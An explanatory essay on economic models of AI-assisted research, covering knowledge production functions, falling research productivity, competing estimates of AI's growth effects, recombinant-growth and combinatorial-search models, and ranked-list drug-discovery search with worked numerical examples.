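# AI as an input to research: economic models of discovery and the evidence on which ideas get explored

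## Research as a production process, and where AI enters it

Economists describe scientific research as a production process, with researchers, equipment and existing knowledge as inputs and new ideas as the output. An idea can be anything from a hardier seed to a cheaper way of etching a circuit. Over the past decade or so, some economists have asked what changes when artificial intelligence (AI) becomes one of the inputs. They have built formal models of AI-aided research, estimated how much AI could raise economic growth, and looked for its effects in laboratories and scientific journals.

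Economists credit ideas with most of the long-run rise in living standards. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains how research can sustain such growth. Ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use the same one at the same time. A million workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the stock per head, and one researcher's discovery can raise everybody's income.

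### The knowledge production function

A knowledge production function is an equation giving the flow of new ideas from researchers, equipment and the existing stock of ideas. The simplest form comes from the economist Paul Romer's work of 1990 and leaves equipment out:

new ideas per year = ω × A × S

A is the stock of ideas, S is the number of researchers, and ω (omega) is their productivity. Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists usually measure A by total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital.

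Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the idea stock, ω × S. If a million researchers produce 2 per cent growth this year, a million will produce 2 per cent every year after that, and two million will produce 4 per cent. Anything that permanently raises ω or S permanently raises the growth rate.

That is a strong result, and it depends on a strong assumption: researchers become more productive in exact proportion to what people already know. Charles Jones relaxes it by putting an exponent φ (phi), smaller than one, on the idea stock:

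new ideas per year = ω × A^φ × S

If φ is above zero, past discoveries still help researchers, though less than proportionally. If φ is below zero, past discoveries get in the way, perhaps because people found the easy things first. The growth rate is now ω × S ÷ A^(1−φ), which shrinks as A grows. With a fixed number of researchers, ideas keep arriving but growth fades towards zero. Steady growth needs a research workforce that keeps expanding, and in the long run the idea stock grows at the growth rate of researchers divided by (1−φ). Researchers cannot outgrow the population for ever, so population growth ends up setting the pace. (Charles Jones also allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, which changes the arithmetic but not the logic.)

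The exponents in these equations are elasticities, each giving the percentage change in output when one input rises by 1 per cent. If a laboratory takes on 1 per cent more researchers and gets 0.5 per cent more results, the elasticity of results with respect to researchers is 0.5. φ is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to the existing stock of ideas.

The elasticity of substitution, a different quantity, measures how easily more of one input or task can make up for less of another. If a laboratory's output depends equally on designing candidate molecules and testing them, and AI makes design ten times as fast, output rises about 3.2-fold with an elasticity of one and 1.8-fold with an elasticity of one half. In the second case, even infinitely fast design could at most double output, because testing would still limit it. Growth models with "weak links" all assume values below one.

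### Falling research productivity

Research productivity is the growth rate of the idea stock divided by the number of researchers. In Romer's equation it is constant at ω, but in Charles Jones's, where the exponent on the idea stock is below one, it falls as knowledge accumulates.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity across industries, products and firms, and found it falling nearly everywhere. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That growth rate, roughly 35 per cent a year, held steady for nearly half a century, but only because the industry kept adding researchers. Doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher's contribution to growth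 has fallen by the same factor, or about 6.8 per cent a year.

Bloom and colleagues also measured research productivity across the whole US economy, because new lines of technology, such as electricity after steam and then semiconductors, could sustain it overall even if it fell within every line. They counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen by a factor of 23 and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, so new lines had not prevented an overall decline.

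The finding depends on what one counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues count proportional improvements, so going from 100 to 110 is equivalent to going from 1,000 to 1,100. They concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That is the right question for growth theory, but exponential growth could be getting harder to achieve even if scientists learn as much per year as they ever did.

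The same data give rough values for the exponent. In chips, the number of researchers grew by 6.8 per cent a year and density by 35 per cent. For growth to hold steady, (1−φ) must equal the first rate divided by the second, which is about 0.2. Charles Jones puts (1−φ) at about 3 for the US economy as a whole, which makes φ about −2. The semiconductor industry is the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, but it is a much milder case than the whole economy, because its many additional researchers produced an enormous amount of progress.

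Charles Jones's accounting helps explain why US growth has not slowed more. He attributes only about a fifth of growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to rising education, better allocation of talent and other resources, and a rising share of people doing research. None of these improvements can continue indefinitely, and he thinks growth at the technological frontier could slow markedly without a new source of research effort.

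### The invention of a method of invention

AI is a candidate for that new source, and the argument for it predates AI. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches studied hybrid corn in American farming. He observed that double-cross hybridisation was a procedure for producing many varieties of corn, each suited to its own locality, rather than a new variety itself. He called it "the invention of a method of inventing".

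Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, apply the phrase to deep learning, a family of methods that trains many-layered neural networks on large quantities of data. They also compare it to the optical lens. Lenses were directly useful in spectacles, but they also had an enormous indirect effect because microscopes and telescopes opened whole fields of inquiry. Many research tools change how people invent in only one field, as genetically engineered laboratory mice did in biomedical research but not aerospace. Cockburn and colleagues find deep learning unusual because it may change the method of research across a very wide range of fields.

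A tool that doubles researchers' output is usually thought to matter more than an ordinary improvement, such as a machine that halves the cost of making shoes. The machine gives the economy a one-time gain, while the research tool gives it more ideas every year, and everyone can use each of them.

In Romer's equation, a higher ω means permanently faster growth. If the exponent φ is below one, a single, permanent doubling of ω raises growth only for a while, and eventually leaves the idea stock 2^(1/(1−φ)) times as large as it would otherwise have been. That factor is 32 at the chip industry's value of φ. At the value for the whole economy it is 1.26, which is less than the economy would gain from doubling the efficiency of ordinary production. To change long-run growth in this version, a tool would have to keep improving. If AI raised ω by 3 per cent every year, and (1−φ) is 3, it would add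 one percentage point to growth for as long as the improvement lasted.

History gives some reason for caution about how much AI will raise growth. Electricity, semiconductors and the internet spread through the whole economy, and Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that many such inventions also automated some of the work of research (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Yet growth stayed at about 2 per cent. One reading, which Jones calls pessimistic but possible, is that growth would have slowed without these inventions, and that AI is the next of them. This fits the evidence of falling research productivity rather well.

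AI's effect on research depends largely on whether it augments human researchers, making them more productive, or automates their work, doing their tasks in their place. Augmentation raises ω, but the number of people stays in the equation. Full automation in effect adds to S, and the number of machines can grow much faster than the number of people. In Charles Jones's version, long-run growth depends on the growth of the research workforce, which in turn depends on population, so machines that count as researchers would remove that limit on growth. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, base their account on augmentation. They expect AI to help most with searching very large sets of possible combinations, and they assume that human judgement will stay hard to replace for about ten years, though they say that whether this holds will depend on how the technology develops.

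### Two views of the size of the effect

Economists who accept most of this still disagree enormously about what AI will do to growth. The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He starts from a result known as Hulten's theorem, by which the gain to the whole economy is the share of its tasks that a technology affects multiplied by the average cost saving on them. Earlier studies supply his numbers:

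- AI could affect about 20 per cent of US labour tasks, weighted by wages.
- Firms could profitably use AI for 23 per cent of those.
- The average saving in total cost on these tasks is 14.4 per cent.

Multiplied together, these give a rise in TFP of 0.66 per cent, spread over ten years. Acemoglu then argues that roughly a quarter of the affected tasks are hard for AI to learn, because success depends on context and has no clear measure, and he supposes that gains on them will be a quarter as large. That lowers the bound to 0.53 per cent. (Agrawal and colleagues quote it as 0.55 per cent.)

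The calculation has the merit of being transparent, but its inputs rest on limited evidence. The 23 per cent comes from a study of only computer vision, and the cost savings come from experiments published in 2023, which used the tools of that time. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a reply by Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

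However, Acemoglu leaves out a possibility that is important for research, that AI changes the process of science. Large advances of this kind seem unlikely to him within ten years, so his calculation does not include the equation for ideas.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that TFP grows by 1 per cent a year, all of it from research, and that AI immediately makes every researcher 10 per cent more productive. In Romer's equation, growth rises to 1.1 per cent, and after ten years TFP is about 1 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. With φ at −2, the gain is about 0.85 per cent, since the extra ideas make the next ones harder to find. Either figure is larger than Acemoglu's bound for everything else that AI does. The example somewhat overstates the gain from research, because it assumes that the improvement arrives everywhere at once and that firms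 use each discovery immediately, when in practice both take years. Even so, a fairly small effect on science would be enough to overturn Acemoglu's estimate.

Agrawal and colleagues contrast Acemoglu's figure with a much higher one from a 2024 paper by Charles Jones. In Jones's thought experiment, AI comes to augment and even replace human innovators, and growth accelerates to perhaps 10 per cent a year. He used that figure to ask how much risk of catastrophe from AI a society should accept in return for such gains, not as a forecast. But he did think it possible that machines would begin to produce ideas themselves, and that the limits set by the number and quality of human researchers would then no longer hold. He is more cautious about timing in his more recent work. In the simulation by Jones and Tonetti in which AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5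 per cent by 2075, because slow tasks hold back fast ones.

Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, attributes the disagreement to whether AI enters the knowledge production function at all. That is nearly right, but it overstates how much the two men differ in principle. Acemoglu leaves science out of a ten-year estimate, but nothing in his method rules out including it over thirty years. The dispute is largely about how soon AI will change research and how much of it will change, and people can measure both.

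### The rate of discovery and its direction

The arguments so far concern the rate of discovery, meaning how many ideas researchers produce and how fast the stock of ideas grows. They don't address the direction of discovery, meaning which ideas researchers look for. The knowledge production function doesn't capture direction because it represents the stock of ideas as a single number, A. A year in which researchers open five new fields can add as much to A as a year in which they all refine the same field.

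AI could lead each scientist to publish more while scientists as a group explore a narrower range of topics. A tool that learns from existing data is likely to be most useful where data are plentiful, and scientists who want results have good reason to work in those areas. Oettl asks whether researchers are "getting better at answering known questions while asking fewer new ones".

The direction of research may also affect the rate of progress. In the US data, research productivity fell even as new lines of technology appeared, but an economy that had kept improving the steam engine instead would surely have done worse. If AI draws researchers towards subjects that are already well studied, it could raise ω for some years but leave later researchers with fewer new fields to work in.

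## Recombining existing ideas: the first growth models with AI search

In the equations of Romer and Charles Jones, existing ideas affect how fast researchers find new ones, but the equations don't specify how this happens. One answer is that most new ideas are combinations of old ones. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. But the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas, so economists who model ideas this way have to explain why growth isn't faster.

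### Weitzman's pairs

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares research to an agricultural station crossing existing plant varieties to get better ones. An inventor takes two existing ideas, spends money developing the pair and, with luck, gets a third idea, which others can then pair with something else. According to the New Things Under the Sun article *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Weitzman's own example was Edison's search for a light-bulb filament, in which he tried thousands of materials.

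With N ideas there are N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so a thousand ideas make about 500,000 pairs and ten thousand make about 50 million. Suppose that researchers with 1,000 ideas can develop 50,000 pairs a year, that their budget grows in proportion to the stock of ideas, and that one in every thousand developed pairs yields a new idea. At 1,000 ideas, they can develop a tenth of all pairs each year and find 50 new ideas. At 10,000 ideas, they can develop only a hundredth of all pairs but find 500 new ideas. The stock of ideas grows by 5 per cent a year in both cases. Untried pairs accumulate, and doubling their number would not change the growth rate, but halving the cost of developing a pair would double it.

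Weitzman's main point is that possible ideas are abundant, so the limit on growth is people's capacity to turn them into usable ones. This explains why growth is not explosive, but, as Charles Jones later complained, it means the combinations play almost no formal part in setting the growth rate. By contrast, Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) explain the Industrial Revolution with a combinatorial model in which a very long period of slow change ends, with probability one, in a sudden takeoff.

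Weitzman's argument implies that an AI program raises growth only if it makes combinations of ideas cheaper to develop or identifies which ones are worth funding. A program that only proposes more combinations adds to the number waiting to be developed.

### Separate parameters for access and search

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, put AI into a model of this kind. They distinguish two jobs that it can do for researchers. One is finding existing knowledge: the company BenchSci, for instance, used AI to extract from millions of papers which compounds, notably antibodies, work in which experiments. The other is predicting which combinations will be valuable, as the company Atomwise did for drug molecules. Each job has its own parameter in their knowledge production function:

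Ȧ = β × L^λ × [(2^(A^φ))^θ − 1] ÷ θ

Ȧ is the number of new ideas per year, L is the number of researchers, and β is a general productivity term. The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's discoveries. The bracket is easiest to read from the inside out:

- A^φ is the number of existing ideas that one researcher can draw on. Because φ lies between zero and one, this is a shrinking share of the total. If φ is one half, a researcher can reach 100 ideas out of 10,000, but only 1,000 out of a million. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this problem the burden of knowledge.
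- 2^(A^φ) is the number of ways to combine those ideas, since each can be either in or out.
- θ measures how well researchers can search the combinations. It is roughly the elasticity of discoveries with respect to the number of combinations, so a low θ means that useful combinations are scarce or hard to find.

The function counts combinations of ideas without regard to how far apart the ideas are. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) includes this distance in its model.

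When θ falls to zero, the expression reduces to β × L^λ × ln(2) × A^φ, where ln(2) is about 0.69. Apart from the constants, this is Charles Jones's function, with φ as the exponent on the idea stock. φ, which was a number to estimate in his version, now represents researchers' access to what others know.

Interpreting φ as an access parameter doesn't fit the aggregate data very well. An access parameter cannot be negative, but the US figures imply a φ of about −2 if researchers do not duplicate each other's work. In the long run, this model can match those figures only if λ is below a third, which means an enormous amount of duplication. The chip industry data do fit the interpretation, with a φ of about 0.8.

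AI could change any of three parameters. Better tools for finding knowledge raise φ, which raises growth permanently, because the long-run growth rate is λ × n ÷ (1 − φ), where n is population growth. If λ is one and n is 1 per cent, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent. Raising β or θ speeds up growth only temporarily, though the effect of θ is temporary only because of an assumption that Agrawal and colleagues add. This ranking is slightly odd, because it implies that better literature search has a lasting effect on growth while better drug prediction has a temporary one. Agrawal and colleagues list Google among the tools that raise φ, but it has not visibly raised long-run growth.

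### From better search to explosive growth

The reason for the extra assumption is easier to see in the simpler version that Agrawal and colleagues use in *AI in Science*, where it describes one of four stages of research. Here a team has access to all A existing ideas. It can combine them one at a time, two at a time and so on, which gives 2^A − 1 combinations. But it can search only an "effective search space" of size J:

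J = [(2^A)^θ − 1] ÷ θ

(The 2026 chapter prints φ for this exponent, but it is the θ of the earlier paper.) If θ is one, J is the full number of combinations. As θ approaches zero, J approaches ln(2) × A, so a team with twice as many ideas can search twice as many combinations. The linear case can be pictured as a researcher who starts from a combination that works and changes one of its A elements at a time, which leaves only A changes to try.

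| Existing ideas (A) | All combinations | J as θ approaches zero | J when θ is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 14 | 30 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 28 | 150 |
| 80 | about 1.2 × 10^24 | 55 | 2,550 |

The choice of θ matters more as the stock of ideas grows. With 20 ideas, a team can search 14 or 30 combinations, depending on θ, out of more than a million. Doubling the stock to 40 ideas doubles J in the first case and multiplies it by five in the second. Doubling it again to 80 multiplies J by 17 in the second case.

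Growth depends on J divided by A, because growth is new ideas as a proportion of existing ones. As θ approaches zero, the ratio stays at 0.69, so a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth, as in Romer's equation. When θ is 0.1, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 3.75 and then to about 32. Each discovery enlarges the space for the next search by more than it enlarges the stock of ideas, so growth keeps accelerating. If discoveries stay proportional to J, the equation gives an infinite stock of ideas at a finite date.

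A smaller θ only postpones this. With θ at 0.01, a team with 20 ideas can search 15 combinations, against 14 in the linear case, a difference nobody could detect in any data. With 1,000 ideas, it can search about 102,000, against 693. Taken at face value, the equation can therefore produce either ordinary growth or an explosion, depending on a difference too small to measure today.

Teams have much the same effect. In the 2019 paper, merging two teams of equal size whose members know different things produces exactly twice the output of one team if θ is zero, because each idea counts once. If θ is above zero, the merged team produces more than twice as much, because ideas from one team can now combine with ideas from the other. For example, if each team has 20 ideas and θ is 0.1, two separate teams search a total of 60 combinations, while the merged team searches 150. AI that improves search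 should therefore also make collaboration more valuable.

### Why the authors rule the explosion out

Agrawal and colleagues avoid the explosion by assuming that θ declines toward zero as knowledge grows. They argue that the number of combinations rises so fast that its complexity eventually overwhelms any search technology. AI can then raise θ and speed up growth, perhaps for a long time, but growth eventually returns to its old long-run rate. They add that unbounded growth rates would break any reasonable growth model and the normal operations of any actual economy. In the 2026 chapter, they call it "trivial" to produce explosive growth from combinatorial search and consider only changes in a steady growth rate. They would already count a rise from 2 to 4 per cent as transformational.

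That seems a sensible restriction, but it settles by assumption the question most people would want the model to answer. The assumption also has to be stronger than the paper states. θ has to fall about as fast as the number of accessible ideas rises, not just approach zero. Suppose θ starts at 0.1 with 20 ideas and halves each time the stock doubles. Then J goes from 30 to 60 to 120, and growth stays steady. If θ halves only each time the stock quadruples, J goes from 30 at 20 ideas to 300 at 80 and 10,200 at 320. Growth then explodes even though θ still approaches zero. Whether AI search could keep θ from falling faster than this is an empirical question, and neither paper estimates θ.

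The 2026 version also limits growth through the team's probability of success. Each combination in the effective search space has the same small chance of yielding an idea good enough to take further, and the team stops at the first success. If that chance is one in a thousand, searching 150 combinations gives a 14 per cent probability of success and searching 2,550 gives 92 per cent. Beyond that, more search hardly helps, because the probability can't exceed 100 per cent. The same limit would eventually stop the steady growth of the linear case. Agrawal and colleagues get their Romer-style equation by assuming that the probability of success is small.

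### What if researchers evaluate every combination?

Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021) keeps combinations at the centre of growth without limiting search in this way. In his model, an idea is a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of N ingredients. Researchers add ingredients to a cookbook and learn how productive all 2^N recipes are. Most recipes are bad. Jones recounts that the economist George Akerlof, on hearing how many combinations there were, asked whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream". Producers use only the best recipes.

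The productivity of each recipe is a random draw from a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal curve, in which extremely good draws are extremely rare. For the simplest case, the exponential distribution, the best of K draws rises in proportion to the logarithm of K. The logarithm of 2^N is ln(2) × N, so the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows at a constant rate, so does productivity. (The number of researchers has to keep growing to make that happen, so population growth sets the pace here too.)

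The same logarithm appears in the linear case of the effective search space, where it is 14 for 20 ingredients and 28 for 40. There it arises because researchers can look at only a tiny part of the space, whereas in Charles Jones's model they look at all of it and nearly everything they find is worse than what they already have. Jones doesn't include AI in the model, but a tool that chooses promising recipes wouldn't help researchers who already evaluate every recipe. It could help only by letting them add ingredients faster.

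The assumption that every recipe gets evaluated is hard to believe if taken literally. Going from 10 ingredients to 11 adds 1,024 recipes, and going from 40 to 41 adds about 1.1 trillion, yet the equation for research counts ingredients and includes no separate effort for evaluating recipes. Steady growth also depends on the shape of the distribution, as Charles Jones acknowledges. Several of the most familiar distributions produce it, but growth accelerates without limit under the lognormal, which has a somewhat thicker tail, and fades away under the Gompertz, a distribution with a much thinner tail that demographers use for life expectancy. The tail therefore determines whether growth is steady in his model, as the assumption about θ does in the model by Agrawal and colleagues.

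He does offer a test, based on how the flow of new ideas changes over time. An older model by the economist Samuel Kortum, with a thick-tailed distribution and no combinations, implies a constant flow of valuable new ideas. US inventors were granted roughly 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits that model. The combinatorial model implies a rising flow of smaller improvements, and patents and academic publications have risen sharply. However, changes in patent law and in firms' reasons for filing could also have raised the patent count.

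Better evidence on recombination comes from drugs, where chemists can identify the ingredients. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, broke patented anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the standard chemical building blocks that govern a molecule's properties. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79 per cent were new combinations of known groups and 13 per cent introduced a new group. The share with new groups declined over time, but among drugs that entered clinical trials, those with new groups were more valuable. In Teng's calibrated model, removing recombination cuts growth by 80 per cent at first and eventually reduces it to zero. These growth estimates come from a model of one small class of drugs, but the counts support Weitzman's picture of research.

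### From ideas to fixed design spaces

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl turn to a different kind of search. They explain that a model of combining ideas might suit AI that approaches human-like general intelligence, but that the uses of AI in discovery they saw looked more like search through fixed design spaces, such as the possible molecules, amino-acid sequences or lines of software code.

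The change removes the source of the explosion. A chemist who discovers a drug does not add an element to the periodic table, so the next chemist searches a space of the same size. That space can still hold billions of candidates, so researchers have to choose which to test first. The 2023 paper handles this by ranking candidates by their predicted chance of success. But a fixed space leaves out how one discovery creates new possibilities for the next, which was the original reason for modelling recombination.

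Their reason for the switch has also weakened since 2023. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues return to recombination to describe how scientists generate ideas, and they credit the latest language models with "impressive powers of combination". They still leave it to human judgement to narrow the space to a promising part and to recognise a good combination.

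## Prioritised search: ranking hypotheses before testing them

In the 2023 model by Agrawal and colleagues, published in *Research Policy* in 2024, a laboratory searches a fixed design space by testing candidates in ranked order, and it pays for each test. The model treats AI as a better predictor than the theory or intuition it replaces. The same equations apply whether the predictor is a chemist or a neural network, so they show what a laboratory gains by switching between them.

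The running example is the search for a small molecule that binds to a protein involved in a disease. N elements allow 2^N designs, so thirty elements allow more than a billion. A predictive model estimates each design's probability q of passing the test, and the laboratory ranks the designs from highest q to lowest.

Agrawal and colleagues treat the sorted list as a hazard function, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients live. A patient's hazard this year is the probability of dying, given that the patient has lived until now. In the search, a discovery takes the place of a death, so the hazard is the probability that the next candidate succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed.

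### From a ranked list to expected profit

The first success is worth 1 to the laboratory, later ones are worth nothing, and each test costs c. If c is 0.04, a test costs 4 per cent of the value of a discovery. Testing a candidate brings in q on average, so the laboratory works down the list until a test succeeds or the next candidate's q is below c. The last candidate worth testing is number z*.

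The rest follows from the list and the test cost:

- **Survival.** The probability that the first z tests all fail is S(z) = (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − q_z).
- **Discovery.** The probability of at least one success is F = 1 − S(z*).
- **Expected tests.** The first test always happens, the second happens only if the first fails, and so on, so D = 1 + S(1) + S(2) + … + S(z* − 1).
- **Expected profit.** This is F − c × D.

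Profit also equals the sum of S(z − 1) × (q_z − c) over all the candidates worth testing. Each candidate contributes its margin, q_z − c, multiplied by S(z − 1), the probability that the laboratory reaches it. A candidate with q_z below c would reduce the total, so the laboratory stops when it reaches one.

When the probabilities are small, F, the chance of a discovery, depends almost entirely on their sum H and is roughly 1 − e^(−H). Five candidates whose probabilities add up to 0.30 give about a 26 per cent chance of a discovery, however the 0.30 is divided among them. But the division greatly affects cost, because a laboratory that starts with its most likely candidates usually needs fewer tests.

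### Three lists

Suppose c is 0.04 and only the top five candidates have a real chance. The table compares an old predictor with two new ones.

| | Old | Better | Top-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, in rank order | 0.08, 0.07, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.20, 0.12, 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.20, then 0.035 four times |
| Most tests worth running | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Chance of discovery (F) | 26.7% | 33.8% | 20% |
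| Expected tests (D) | 4.34 | 2.50 | 1 |
| Expected profit | 0.093 | 0.238 | 0.160 |

With the old predictor, the chance that all five tests fail is 0.92 × 0.93 × 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.96, or 73.3 per cent. With the better predictor, the laboratory is more likely to find a drug, runs fewer tests and makes more than twice the profit.

The top-heavy predictor identifies one excellent candidate and puts the expected value of testing each of the other four just below the cost of a test. The laboratory therefore tests once and stops, even if the test fails. It makes more profit than with the old predictor but is less likely to find a drug. On average it runs 3.34 fewer tests, which saves 0.134, while its chance of finding a drug falls by 6.7 percentage points, which loses 0.067.

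The laboratory is better off as a result, but patients may be worse off. If the drug is worth more than about twice as much to society as to the laboratory, society would have done better with the old predictor. Cheaper testing would also reverse the result. At a cost of 0.03, the laboratory would test all five candidates on the top-heavy list and have a 30.6 per cent chance of a discovery.

The comparison changes again if the laboratory has other projects. The old list gives about 6 discoveries per hundred tests and the top-heavy list gives 20. If the laboratory moved on to an equally promising problem after each failure, the top-heavy list would therefore lead to over three times as many discoveries with the same number of tests, but the laboratory would give up on each problem much sooner. Better prediction can raise the total number of discoveries and still lower the chance that anyone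 solves a particular problem.

### When prediction makes discovery "better, faster, cheaper"

Agrawal and colleagues state a condition under which a new predictor gives "better, faster, cheaper" innovation, meaning a higher chance of discovery, fewer expected tests and more profit. The new list must have a higher cumulative hazard than the old one at every rank up to the old stopping point, so that after each test a success is more likely to have occurred. Individual probabilities further down the new list may be lower than those at the same ranks on the old one, as long as the cumulative hazard remains higher.

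If survival is lower at every rank, F is higher because it equals one minus survival at the last rank, and D is lower because it is a sum of survival probabilities. Both changes raise profit.

This assumes that the laboratory keeps the same maximum number of tests. The top-heavy list meets the condition at all five ranks. If the laboratory insisted on running up to five tests, it would have a 30.6 per cent chance of success with 4.04 expected tests, a higher chance and fewer tests than with the old list. The chance of discovery falls only because the laboratory is free to stop earlier and gains by doing so.

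A predictor can also raise both the chance of discovery and the number of tests. Suppose it makes eight candidates worth testing, with probabilities of 0.09, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 and then 0.05 four times. The chance of discovery rises to 40.4 per cent and profit to 0.154, but the expected number of tests rises to 6.24, so discovery is neither faster nor cheaper. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge both this case and the opposite one. Once the stopping point moves, their condition guarantees only that profit rises, because profit would rise even at the old stopping point and the laboratory moves only if doing so raises profit further.

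In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues use a simpler search in which this problem cannot arise. A generative model proposes molecules one at a time, each with the same average probability γ of working. The team knows that exactly one molecule works and keeps testing until it finds it. The expected number of tests is 1 ÷ γ, so raising γ from 0.05 to 0.10 cuts the expected number from 20 to 10. Better AI always speeds up discovery here, but only because the team never gives up. Agrawal and colleagues think this version is closer to how many scientific teams now use AI, but the ranked list seems the better model for projects that firms can abandon.

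### Weitzman's boxes, and why risky candidates come first

The method of searching down a list comes from Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). He imagines Pandora facing closed boxes, each with an uncertain reward, a cost to open and a delay before she learns what is inside. She opens them one at a time and can keep only the best reward she finds. To plan this directly, she would have to consider every possible sequence of boxes and results.

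Weitzman proved that a searcher needs only one number for each box, its reservation price. This is the sure reward that would make her indifferent between stopping with it and paying to open the box while keeping the sure reward as a fallback. She opens boxes in order of reservation price, highest first, and stops when she has found a reward larger than every remaining reservation price.

Suppose a box contains v with probability q and is otherwise empty. Its reservation price r solves q × v + (1 − q) × r − c = r, which gives r = v − c ÷ q. If v and c are the same for every box, the order depends only on q. Agrawal and colleagues get their ranked list from this special case.

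When payoffs differ, it can be better to test the candidate less likely to succeed first. Suppose that one molecule has a 10 per cent chance of being worth 1, another has a 5 per cent chance of being worth 2, and testing either costs 0.04. Both have an expected value of 0.10, but the reservation price is 0.6 for the safer molecule and 1.2 for the riskier one, so the laboratory should test the riskier one first. This is because a success ends the search, and a laboratory that starts with the riskier molecule still has a 95 per cent chance of going on to test the other.

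But a long shot doesn't always come first. If the riskier molecule were worth only 1.2, its reservation price would be 0.4 and it would be tested second.

In an example from Weitzman, a company is looking for a cheaper production process. Project alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Project omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Alpha is worth 55.5 on its own and omega only 19.7, yet the company should start with omega, because it can skip alpha if omega succeeds and still try alpha if omega fails. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains, for a similar example, that a searcher who opened the safer box first would open the riskier one next whatever she found, so the first result would not help her decide whether to continue.

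The gain from the right order is small here, since the total value is 56.3 starting with omega and 55.9 starting with alpha. The gain also depends on being able to continue after the first project. A company that could afford only one project should choose alpha, as should a researcher whose grant will pay for a single attempt. The result therefore probably applies more to large drug companies than to young academics.

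In *Superhuman Science*, an earlier version of this line of work, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022) argue that better prediction can itself favour risky candidates. The reservation price v − c ÷ q is most sensitive to q when q is small. Suppose c is 0.04, a safe molecule is worth 1 with probability 0.10, and a risky one is worth 1.4 with probability 0.05. Both have a reservation price of 0.6. If a new predictor raises the first probability to 0.12 and the second to only 0.06, the risky molecule moves ahead, with a reservation price of 0.73 against 0.67. They suggest that AI could therefore lead to more radical discoveries. However, a risky molecule also drops down the list faster than a safe one when its probability falls. A better predictor lowers many probabilities as well as raising some, so the overall effect could favour either risky or safe molecules.

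### Rival laboratories

In the basic model, one laboratory searches alone. Agrawal and colleagues sketch an extension in which several laboratories search at the same time, each working down its own list of different candidates, until one succeeds. A laboratory then discovers the drug at a given rank only if its candidate at that rank works and no laboratory, itself included, has already succeeded.

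This gives laboratories a choice between a crowded problem with a good predictor and an emptier one with a worse predictor. In the example above, a laboratory working alone with the better list has a 33.8 per cent chance of a discovery. With four equally well-equipped rivals, its chance under the formula is 25 per cent, slightly less than it would have alone with the old list. The crowded problem is still more profitable, at 0.190 against 0.093, because a rival's early success also saves the laboratory the cost of further tests.

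That figure is too high because the formula doesn't account for ties. With five laboratories, it treats each one's 20 per cent chance of success on the first test as a chance at the whole prize, even though two might succeed at once. If laboratories that tie share the prize, the profit falls to 0.115. Even then, the less crowded problem is more profitable only once there are six rivals.

So a good predictor can attract quite a few laboratories before crowding discourages the next one. If good predictors exist mainly for heavily studied subjects, AI could narrow the range of research in this way even if every laboratory chooses sensibly.

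### Testing for information

A laboratory tests a candidate in the hope that it will work, but every result, including a failure, is also data that can improve the predictor. Economists and computer scientists distinguish between exploitation, which uses existing knowledge to get results, and exploration, which seeks new knowledge that might lead to better results later.

Exploration can change the order of testing. Under uncertainty sampling, the laboratory tests the candidates about which the predictor is least certain, while under diversity sampling it tests candidates from parts of the design space where data are scarce. It may therefore test a candidate with a low chance of success before a more promising one, because the result would improve the ranking of the remaining candidates. Information is most valuable when it could change a decision, so a result that helps separate candidates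 whose expected value is just above the cost of a test from those just below it is worth more than a result about a group of near-certain failures.

Agrawal and colleagues describe the laboratory as choosing among whole hazard functions, each the result of a different mix of exploration and exploitation. They don't solve for the best mix. The usual model of this trade-off is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler learns which of several slot machines pays best by playing them. That model doesn't fit here because the search ends with the first success and because testing one molecule also reveals something about similar ones. Agrawal and colleagues expect laboratories to have to rely on rules of thumb.

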